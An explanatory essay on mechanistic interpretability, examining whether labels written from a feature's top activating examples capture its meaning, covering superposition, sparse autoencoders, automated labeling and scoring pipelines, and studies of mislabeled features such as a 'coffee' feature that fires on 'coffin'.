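# Whether a learned feature's meaning can be read from the inputs that activate it

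## What a feature is, and what it would be to read its meaning

In research on neural networks, a feature is a component inside a trained network whose activity researchers can measure and which they try to name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes features that the AI company Anthropic extracted from one of its Claude models in 2024, including a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, a "code error" feature and one for "sycophantic praise". Researchers normally choose such a name, or label, by looking at the inputs on which the component is most active and writing down what they have in common. Whether the label gives the component's meaning is a question partly about networks and partly about meaning, and stating it clearly requires some terms from both subjects.

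### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new numbers from the old ones. A neuron is one of the units that do this. It multiplies the incoming numbers by weights set during training, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that token.

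If a layer has 512 neurons, its state at any token is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns each neuron a positive or negative weight. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which measures how far the state extends along the direction. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on that neuron. Many researchers suppose that networks represent the properties of an input along such directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

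### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Naming neurons one by one is the simplest plan, and it works for neurons like the one Barez and colleagues describe, which activates strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone alters its activation. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and of one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

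The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the layer records more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. A layer holds a single number, *h*, and has to record two properties, each of which an input has with a small probability *p*, independently of the other. The first property adds 1 to *h* and the second subtracts 1. Applying a ReLU to *h* then recovers the first property, and applying a ReLU to −*h* recovers the second. This fails only when an input has both properties, because their contributions cancel to zero and the input looks as if it had neither. The probability of that is *p*², so if *p* is one in a hundred, it happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the readout accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in each property.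 A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the properties are. Rare properties can therefore share space with little error, provided that the readout is nonlinear.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise in other ways. Shi and colleagues point out that when two properties are represented by directions at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to a pair of neurons, both neurons respond to both properties even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause. In a simple example, one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss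 (a measure of error) of about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always has to guess between two answers, but the average loss falls to about 0.7. Training to reduce loss therefore favors a neuron that responds to two unrelated situations. Whatever the cause in a particular network, a single label often describes a neuron poorly.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers therefore look for better units among the directions. Their most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder takes the layer's list of activations **x** and computes an activation for each feature *i*:

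$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are lists of constants. The reconstruction then puts the layer's state together again out of the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ says how much of that direction goes into the sum.

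Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce both the squared distance between **x** and its reconstruction and the total of the feature activations. Penalizing the total drives most activations to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Some later designs replace this penalty with a cap on the number of active features. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096.

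This procedure makes no reference to concepts such as bridges or coffee, so someone has to name the features afterwards. It also doesn't use the rest of the network. A feature is in the dictionary only because it helps reconstruct a layer's state from a small number of active features. Bricken and colleagues note that the decomposition doesn't use a direction's effects on the model's output, and they consider this an advantage because those effects can then serve as a check. According to Barez and colleagues, the dictionaries of two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, though frequent and semantically clear features are more likely to recur.

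### Two senses of "feature"

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects it can refer to, including neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out some task). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers call a unit of a sparse autoencoder a "latent" to avoid this ambiguity. These objects are all inside the network, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out a worse ambiguity. Sometimes "feature" refers to a neuron or a direction, and sometimes it refers to something in the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

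Williams had collected examples in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In an influential 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues write of features that "are connected by weights", which can only be parts of a network, but also of "dog related features, including heads", which can only be parts of a dog. In a 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for things such as the colour red, but they also call curve detectors features.

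Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. Williams and colleagues argue that this distinction separates two research questions. One is which contents a model represents, for instance whether a language model represents facts about the world or only patterns in how words are used. The other is which parts of the model carry those contents.

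From here on, "feature" always means an internal component: a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit with a measurable activation. What is true of an input, such as its being about coffee, is a property of the input. This definition deliberately leaves out any tie to a concept, because that tie is in dispute here, and a feature may turn out to have no content at all. Ronge and colleagues likewise use the word for a unit of the autoencoder and leave its relation to human concepts open. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a structure in the space of activations whose activation both predicts a concept and bears causally on it. Such structures are reasonable to look for, but this definition assumes the tie to a concept.

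### Sets of things and what words mean

The extension of a word or label is the set of things to which it applies. Two labels can have the same extension but different meanings. The stock example in philosophy is "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys", which apply to the same animals, near enough, although a person can understand one without ever having heard of the other organ. Someone shown all the animals with hearts could not tell from the animals alone which of the two descriptions had been used to select them.

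The inputs that activate a feature also form a set, and whoever labels the feature has to infer a description from that set. A researcher is better placed than the zoologist because she can write a sentence about an imaginary creature with a heart and no kidneys, feed it to the network and see how the feature responds. But this gives her only one more activation, and she can't tell from the number alone whether the response is correct or a mistake.

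### Four inferences

Suppose someone writes a label after studying a feature's top activating examples, the inputs in some dataset on which its activation is highest, and takes the label to give the feature's meaning. That takes four inferences:

- from the top activating examples to the response profile, which is the feature's activation on every possible input;
- from the response profile to what the network uses the feature for;
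- from that use to the feature's content, which has to allow for the possibility of error;
- from the content to the meaning of the human word in the label.

Each of them can fail separately, and evidence that secures one may have no bearing on the next.

Inferring the response profile from examples means generalizing from a sample to a population, but the sample isn't random. It comes from one dataset and only from the highest activations. Bricken and colleagues suspected that there was some polysemanticity in the low activations of their features, and Ronge and colleagues take their title from a coffee feature that also fires on "coffin". This is the easiest of the four inferences to improve, because a researcher can always measure more inputs across the whole range of activations.

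Even a complete response profile would describe only what activates a feature. Sharkey and colleagues separate the causes of a component's activation from what happens once it is active, and want an account of both. A feature could track a property perfectly even if later layers did not use it. Shi and colleagues likewise note that a feature someone has described well in words need not be one that the network uses, and they grade claims about features on six levels to keep the evidence for each separate. The claim that a suitable decoder can read a property off the layer is near the bottom. The claim that the feature drives behaviour is higher, and it requires an intervention that changes the activation and shows that the output changes along the supposed route. Shi and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values during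 training came close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations, which is a reason to be cautious about good scores.

Knowing how a network uses a feature may not settle what the feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats, and not for dogs or for cat-shaped things. Suppose a feature in an image network fires on cats, drives the output "cat", and also fires on a toy cat. Firing on the toy is an error if the feature represents cats, but not if it represents cat-shaped things. Its activations and effects are the same on either reading. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accordingly lists three separate conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent.

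The third condition, about misrepresentation, is contested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces all three conditions to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding but rejects this one. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, and that a test for representation doesn't need the condition. That may be right, but anyone who labels a feature still needs the idea of misrepresentation. If a feature labeled "cat" fires on a toy, they have to decide whether the feature or the label is wrong.

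The last inference is from content to a human word, and the word may say more than the feature represents, or something slightly different. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which image models recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape. If a feature represented just that texture, its top activating examples would include many elephants, and most people would label it "elephant", but that word also applies to an elephant in silhouette, where no hide is visible. In other cases, there may be no suitable word. Barez and colleagues allow that a network can have stable, reusable concepts that people have no natural way to describe, and they add that most research has kept to concepts people readily understand. Sharkey and colleagues warn of a related bias, in which people who interpret examples bring their own categories and may find them in a model that uses different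 ones.

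## How a label is written from the strongest examples

Neuronpedia, a public website of dashboards for features, has a page on feature 118595 from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The page labels the feature "references to specific philosophical concepts and figures related to Wittgenstein". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote that label at a bot's request. The feature belongs to a set of autoencoders that Neuronpedia credits to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The dashboard's text comes from SlimPajama, a public training corpus, and consists of 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.044 per cent of tokens, which would be roughly 1,400 tokens.

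GPT-4o mini's label is therefore a guess about the feature's whole response profile, based on a few places in a modest amount of text. Research groups produce most labels in much the same way, though they make different choices at each step.

### From a corpus to a sentence

The first step is to choose a dataset, which determines which features can be labelled. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations of dictionaries of 131,000 features. On average, about 30 per cent of the features in a layer activated 200 times or fewer, including the 15 per cent of all features that never activated. With text closer to the training data, the share that never activated fell to 1 per cent.

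The second step is to run the text through the model and store each feature's activation on every token. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used, fewer than 60 features were active at a time.

The excerpts shown to the labeler are usually picked as in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and, for each neuron, kept the five that contained the highest activations on a single token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). The Wittgenstein label comes from a method based on this work, which Neuronpedia lists as *oai_token-act-pair* and describes as OpenAI's prompt with support for newer models.

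Other groups sample from several bands of activation. Bricken and colleagues showed their labeling model examples from different quantiles, and Paulo and colleagues did the same, using 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature. Neither sampling the whole range nor using only the top examples is always better. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got the label "the concept of a buffer" from the top examples alone. Excerpts from the whole range gave a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's activity much better. For another feature, the top examples gave a good label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions, articles and words of quantity that did little better than chance.

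The labeler also needs to know which tokens in an excerpt were active. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of the tokens with their activations. Lee and colleagues objected that the list is hard to follow and takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself. They printed the excerpt normally and listed the strongly active tokens after it, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, five of the researchers, who didn't know which prompt had produced which label, gave those from the new prompt an average of 4.3 out of 5 and those from the old one 3.5. When GPT-4 wrote them, the ratings were almost the same. Paulo and colleagues put markers around the active tokens and give their strengths underneath. One example in their prompt marks "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", followed by the label "common idioms in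 text conveying positive sentiment".

The label also depends on the instructions given to the labeling model. Paulo and colleagues tell the model to be concise, let it ignore uninformative examples and forbid it to list several possible interpretations. If the excerpts contain two unrelated patterns, the model therefore has to merge them or drop one. On another dashboard, Neuronpedia prints the labeling model's reasoning, which includes rules that the label must give a specific pattern in 3 to 20 words and must not open with phrases such as "words related to". For a feature with Welsh and Gaelic tokens, the reasoning includes the candidate "Celtic languages and culture" and a check that it has four words and no forbidden opening.

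Some methods give the labeler more than excerpts. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* shows it the 24 tokens around the peak activation and ten output tokens that the feature promotes. The Wittgenstein page also lists promoted tokens, starting with "language", but the method that produced its label uses only the input text.

### Two ways to score a label

Bills and colleagues also introduced the first widely used score, called simulation. A second model, the simulator, receives the label and some text, and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

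$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has the label "hot drinks" and the test text has six tokens.

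| Token | She | drank | coffee | with | warm | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The numerator is 56, and the sums of squares under the two roots are 80 for the predictions and 56 for the real activations, so *r* = 56/√(80 × 56), or about 0.84. The label misses the activation on "milk" entirely but still gets a high score, because the prediction is right about the largest number.

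Six tokens are too few for a real test, but real tests have also been small. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. The top excerpts are there because a random sample would contain hardly any activity to predict, but they also make the score depend more on the strongest activations.

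Paulo and colleagues instead judge a label by how well it separates the excerpts that activate a feature from those that don't, because an autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly every token. In their detection test, a scoring model reads the label and five whole excerpts in random order, then answers 1 or 0 for whether each excerpt activates the feature. Their main comparisons use 100 activating excerpts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that don't activate it. The score is the share of correct answers.

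The invented "hot drinks" feature activates on five of ten excerpts. The scorer picks the three of those that mention coffee or tea and misses the two about cold milk. It also picks one about cocoa, which does not activate the feature, and correctly rejects the other four. Seven of its ten answers are right, for a score of 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Three of the four excerpts it picks are active (a precision of 0.75), and it finds three of the five active ones (a recall of 0.6). A label that is too broad tends to lower precision, and one that is too narrow tends to lower recall.

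Paulo and colleagues use a variant of detection called fuzzing to test where in an excerpt the feature fires, which detection doesn't measure. They mark some tokens, and the scorer has to judge whether the markers are in the right place. The two tests can give different scores for the same label. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right sort of token but included too little about the surrounding text. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to work out which part of the address was active.

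The median label of Paulo and colleagues scored 0.74 on detection, which is far from perfect but well above the 0.51 for labels assigned at random and the 0.54 for labels of features from an untrained autoencoder. Human ratings of 81 labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Scores also depend on how the scorer applies a label. In the detection prompt, a sample answer for the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" marks an excerpt about a tackle and a guard as a match and one about a defensive end as a non-match, although neither mentions a tight end.

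### From image patches to millions of features

Researchers on image networks used top activating examples long before anyone automated the writing of labels. In a 2013 paper on visualizing convolutional networks, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations of each selected unit in an image classifier, with the matching image patches beside them. A reader could see, for instance, that all nine patches were dog faces. A person can do this for a few dozen units, but Bills and colleagues set out to label 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

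OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all of the neurons. On its web page about the work, it reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number of these high-scoring neurons at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of the total, and found many errors even in their labels. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons with a weaker simulator, the average score was about 0.12. OpenAI also reports that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that the method did worse on larger models. It suggests that a label may score poorly because the neuron is polysemantic or because people have no word for what it responds to.

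Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to provide better units to label than neurons. Bricken and colleagues applied automated labeling to autoencoder features in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Paulo and colleagues compared autoencoder features with neurons directly and found that the features scored significantly higher, even against only the most active neurons on each token. The number of units also rose, from hundreds of thousands of neurons to millions of features, and the cost of labeling them became the obstacle.

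Paulo and most of his colleagues work at the research group EleutherAI, which published an earlier version of the pipeline in July 2024. EleutherAI estimated that, at that month's prices, labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. In their later paper, Paulo and his colleagues estimate that writing the labels costs $200 per million features. Scoring costs more. For 100,000 features, detection with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $590. Simulation with the same model costs about $3,600 if it predicts all the activations in an excerpt at once, and $18,700 if it predicts one token at a time. The cheaper form of simulation requires the model's token probabilities, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer.

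The savings didn't seem to lower the quality of the labels much. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama, Claude and a human got similar scores. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Asking the model to reason step by step first took much longer and didn't significantly improve the results.

### Several labels for one feature

Most of these pipelines produce one label per feature, which works badly for polysemantic neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that groups the excerpts before labelling them. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top one per cent of a feature's activations. A separate model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the lists into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group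 after reading the 20 excerpts in it that activate the feature most strongly. PRISM always returns five labels, and if they are close in meaning, the feature probably responds to one thing. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic, the labels ranged from quantities and time periods to indefinite articles.

To test a label, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compare the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random ones. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single label of Bills and colleagues. This comparison favors PRISM because it counts only the best of five attempts. All five labels together averaged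 0.65, about the same as the single label. If the five describe different things, PRISM still covers more of what the neuron responds to, with about the same accuracy.

The results for autoencoder features are weaker. Kopf and colleagues write that PRISM's best label leads in every setting, but in their figures for Gemma features, PRISM scores 0.54 and a rival method that also uses the feature's effects scores 0.58. The average over PRISM's five labels for these features is 0.43, which is below chance. An autoencoder is supposed to have separated unrelated meanings already, so forcing a split into five may produce labels for groups that don't exist.

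*NeuronScope* (2026) also allows several meanings per neuron, but it revises each label repeatedly using the neuron's activations. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses vague labels differently, by replacing free text with a structured notation. It reports that labels in this notation are as accurate as those in ordinary language, and more concise and consistent.

### Labels without examples

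SAEVerbalizer, a system from 2026, does away with the excerpts when it writes a label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that a summary of examples describes what the examples have in common, and that this may differ from what the feature represents. They take the feature's direction from the autoencoder and add it to a language model's internal state while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation:

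$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here **h** is the state at a token, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, $\bar n$ is the average size of the states at the tokens where the direction is added, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. The researchers train the layers after this point to turn the altered state into a label. The direction is the only part of the input that differs between features.

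The training still needs correct answers, and Meng and colleagues take them from Neuronpedia, whose labels come from top activating examples. A language model first filters these labels, keeping those that are specific and fit the examples consistently, for features whose examples share a coherent pattern. The test also uses Neuronpedia's labels. A language model compares each new label with the existing one, and the score is the share of features on which the two agree. The best version of the system scored 52 per cent on 1,000 features that met the training standard and 56 per cent on 1,000 that met a stricter one. Before training, the same model scored less than 2 per cent on both.

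Labels made from activating examples therefore remain the standard for both the new system's training and its main test. If the system finds a better label than Neuronpedia's, the test counts it as an error unless the judge considers the two equivalent. Meng and colleagues concede that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct, and that the system may inherit errors from its training labels. To show that a new label is an improvement, they go back to the top activating examples. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new system labels it "forever". The evidence for "forever" is that the strongest activation consistently falls on that word.

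But the agreement does show that a feature's direction carries a good deal of information about which texts activate it, because the test features were not in the training set and the system never sees their excerpts. Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once, which the system had labeled "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", and the system produced "love of coffee". A table that matched directions to stored labels would not do that. However, this is one of a few selected examples.

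### Choosing the test inputs

In all these methods, the evidence comes from text that someone collected for another purpose. A person who doubted a label would write a sentence to test it, and a language model can do the same. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its label after seeing the neuron's activations, which raised the scores. FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues published in 2023, measures this skill. It uses artificial functions because their correct descriptions are known in advance, unlike those of real features. An agent (a language model that can act over several steps) chooses inputs, sees the outputs, forms a hypothesis and tries again. The agents often worked out a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, such as an exception in a small part of its range.

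Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, apply the idea to features of Google's Gemma 2 models and to neurons in networks with few connections. Their agent proposes several competing labels, writes prompts to tell them apart and revises the labels after each round. They report that this produces better labels than a single pass, along with a record of the tests behind each label. Such an agent can measure how a feature responds to a sentence that no corpus contains, but it tests only the labels it has proposed.

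### The case for the method

Reading excerpts is the only approach so far that has labeled millions of features, and the labels are useful even if many are poor. Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has a feature for Wittgenstein can search the labels in seconds and then study a few candidates closely. A feature with no simple description tends to get a low score, so the researcher can pass over it or try another method.

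The other argument is that a label is a prediction that can be tested. Huang and colleagues read each label as the claim that a neuron activates on all the inputs the label describes and on no others. Anyone with access to the model can test that claim on new text, as Huang and colleagues did when they found that many high-scoring labels fail. On this view, the labeling model only has to supply a hypothesis worth testing. OpenAI likewise cautions that its own labels describe a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar text.

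A researcher could easily test the Wittgenstein label with two sentences, one about the private language argument that leaves out the philosopher's name and one about a concert by his brother, the pianist Paul Wittgenstein. If the feature activates on the second but not the first, it is more likely responding to the surname than to the philosophy.

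## What the strongest examples leave out

Ronge and colleagues ran many small tests of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that contains the Wittgenstein feature. They used public autoencoders with about 33,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by a language model. For each feature they studied, they wrote short texts and recorded which tokens activated it. They then steered the feature, raising or lowering its activation by hand to see how the output changed. These tests check whether a label that fits a feature's top activating examples also fits the rest of its response profile.

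### Features that fire outside their labels

In layer 29, a feature with the label "references to coffee" fires on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". The two words have little in common except the letters "coff". To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral that ended in "lowered the". Normally the model continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket", which means much the same but lacks those letters.

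A feature in layer 18 is labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", but it also fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". When the researchers amplified it, the model changed its example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, which fits the label. But when they amplified it on the prompt "My day starts", the model wrote about what happens "in the morning" and never mentioned Morocco. Another feature is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fires on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, and also on the exposure of a photograph. When the researchers suppressed it, the model replaced "exposure" with "way a picture looks" in a sentence about camera settings.

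Ronge and colleagues argue that the "coff" and "mor" features undermine the wider claim that autoencoders extract features akin to human concepts. The results are clearer evidence against the features' labels. A model that writes text one token at a time needs some way to handle pieces of words, and "words containing coff" would describe the feature in layer 29 quite well. For the exposure feature, the researchers leave open whether the label is wrong, the steering failed or the feature combines several concepts.

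Ordinary web text discusses coffee much more often than coffins, so the labeling model may have missed the coffins because the strongest excerpts contained none. The same pipeline labeled a layer 1 feature "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", presumably because both words were in the excerpts. More text, or text from other sources, would therefore correct some labels of this kind, but only where the unexpected uses are common enough to appear.

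Some labels are much further off. A feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" is active on more than 96 per cent of tokens. The label may describe the feature's peaks, but not most of its activity. Other features have their strongest activation on the marker that the software puts at the start of every text. One of them, labelled "monetary values and financial information", has an activation of 156 there. Steering this feature still moved the output towards money, if somewhat erratically, so the label was not entirely wrong.

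The researchers also found labels that held up, including those for phrases such as "would have", lists and expressions of sadness. Their main example was a different coffee feature, in layer 18. It fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, though not on "portafilter" or "crema", and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from irrelevant to plainly about coffee. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to study a representative sample and chose examples to warn against generalizing from successes. Their paper shows that bad labels exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are.

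### Features that miss part of what their labels cover

The inputs that activate a feature can't show which similar inputs fail to activate it. Someone who wanted to use a feature that fires on harmful requests as an alarm would need to know how many such requests it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) presents a way to estimate this. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

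For each feature, the researchers collect 15 activating excerpts from 2 million tokens of text. They take the ten with the highest activations and draw the other five at random, favoring stronger activations. GPT-4.1 mini reads the excerpts and writes ten new texts of the same kind. In the researchers' example, the excerpts all mention watermelons, and the new texts mention them in different situations. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. Because the procedure doesn't use a label, a badly worded label can't cause a low score. When the researchers added labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

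They applied the method to an autoencoder with 1 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and most of the features they tested scored well. Of these, 1,347 also scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of how well a label predicts a feature's activity. Eighty-two of these well-labeled features, or about 6 per cent, fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

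A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written unsuitable texts. To rule this out, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's activating excerpts, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators rated 79 per cent of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83 per cent of real activating excerpts. So these features do fail to activate on texts that a person would put in the same category. The study provides little evidence about harder cases, because it excluded features that fired too rarely to yield 15 excerpts and features that often stopped firing when the researchers cut the excerpts to about 20 tokens. These two filters removed almost four-fifths of the 10,000 features in the original sample.

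One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a more general one on some of the inputs where the general one should activate. This results from how autoencoders learn, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer records that a token begins with L by adding a vector **p**, and that it is the word "lion" by adding a vector **c**. Both vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The layer's state on "lion" is **p** + **c**. An autoencoder with one feature for each vector needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct this state, so the penalty on the sum of the activations is 2.

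The autoencoder can do better by changing the direction of the "lion" feature to

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Because "lion" always begins with L, this one feature can reconstruct the state exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, while the first-letter feature stays at zero. Training therefore favors a first-letter feature that fires on words beginning with L, except for "lion" and any other word with its own feature. A cap on the number of active features creates the same incentive, because reconstructing the state takes one active feature instead of two.

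Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured absorption for first letters in autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. To find the features that stood for each letter, they used a probe, a simple classifier limited to *k* features, and raised *k* one step at a time. Raising *k* from one to two markedly improved the predictions for L, which meant that the autoencoder had split the property between two features, but hardly changed those for N. They then found that absorption was more frequent in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Tian and colleagues likewise found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of autoencoder.

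No change to the labeling method would prevent absorption. The top activating examples of the L feature would all be words beginning with L, so anyone would label it "words beginning with L". An accurate label would also have to list the L words that don't activate the feature, and the top examples don't include those. Larger dictionaries contain more specific features, but the general ones may then have more exceptions.

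Ronge and colleagues found such gaps among features for coffee, though they didn't determine the cause. A feature in layer 27 is labeled "words related to coffee", but it fired on only two of the coffee terms they tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Another is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". That label is too broad, because the feature doesn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself, and too narrow, because it fires after "cup of" and "drank" even if the drink is poison.

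They also tested whether labels can tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. They then compared the features' activations on each group, after adjusting for how strongly each feature fires in general. The feature with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five groups. But some of the phrases were odd, such as "espresso diplomacy" for a feature about the cultural significance of coffee. With only ten phrases per label, a poor result may reflect the choice of phrases as much as the labels.

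### Error rates and near misses

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had already counted errors in both directions for the labels that GPT-4 gave to neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find inputs that fit a label but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To find inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label.

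On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the inputs that fit their labels (the precision), and 50 per cent of the inputs on which they fired fit the label (the recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the combined score for precision and recall was zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. But the simulation scores hardly helped to identify the best labels, since their correlation with the combined score was −0.1. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

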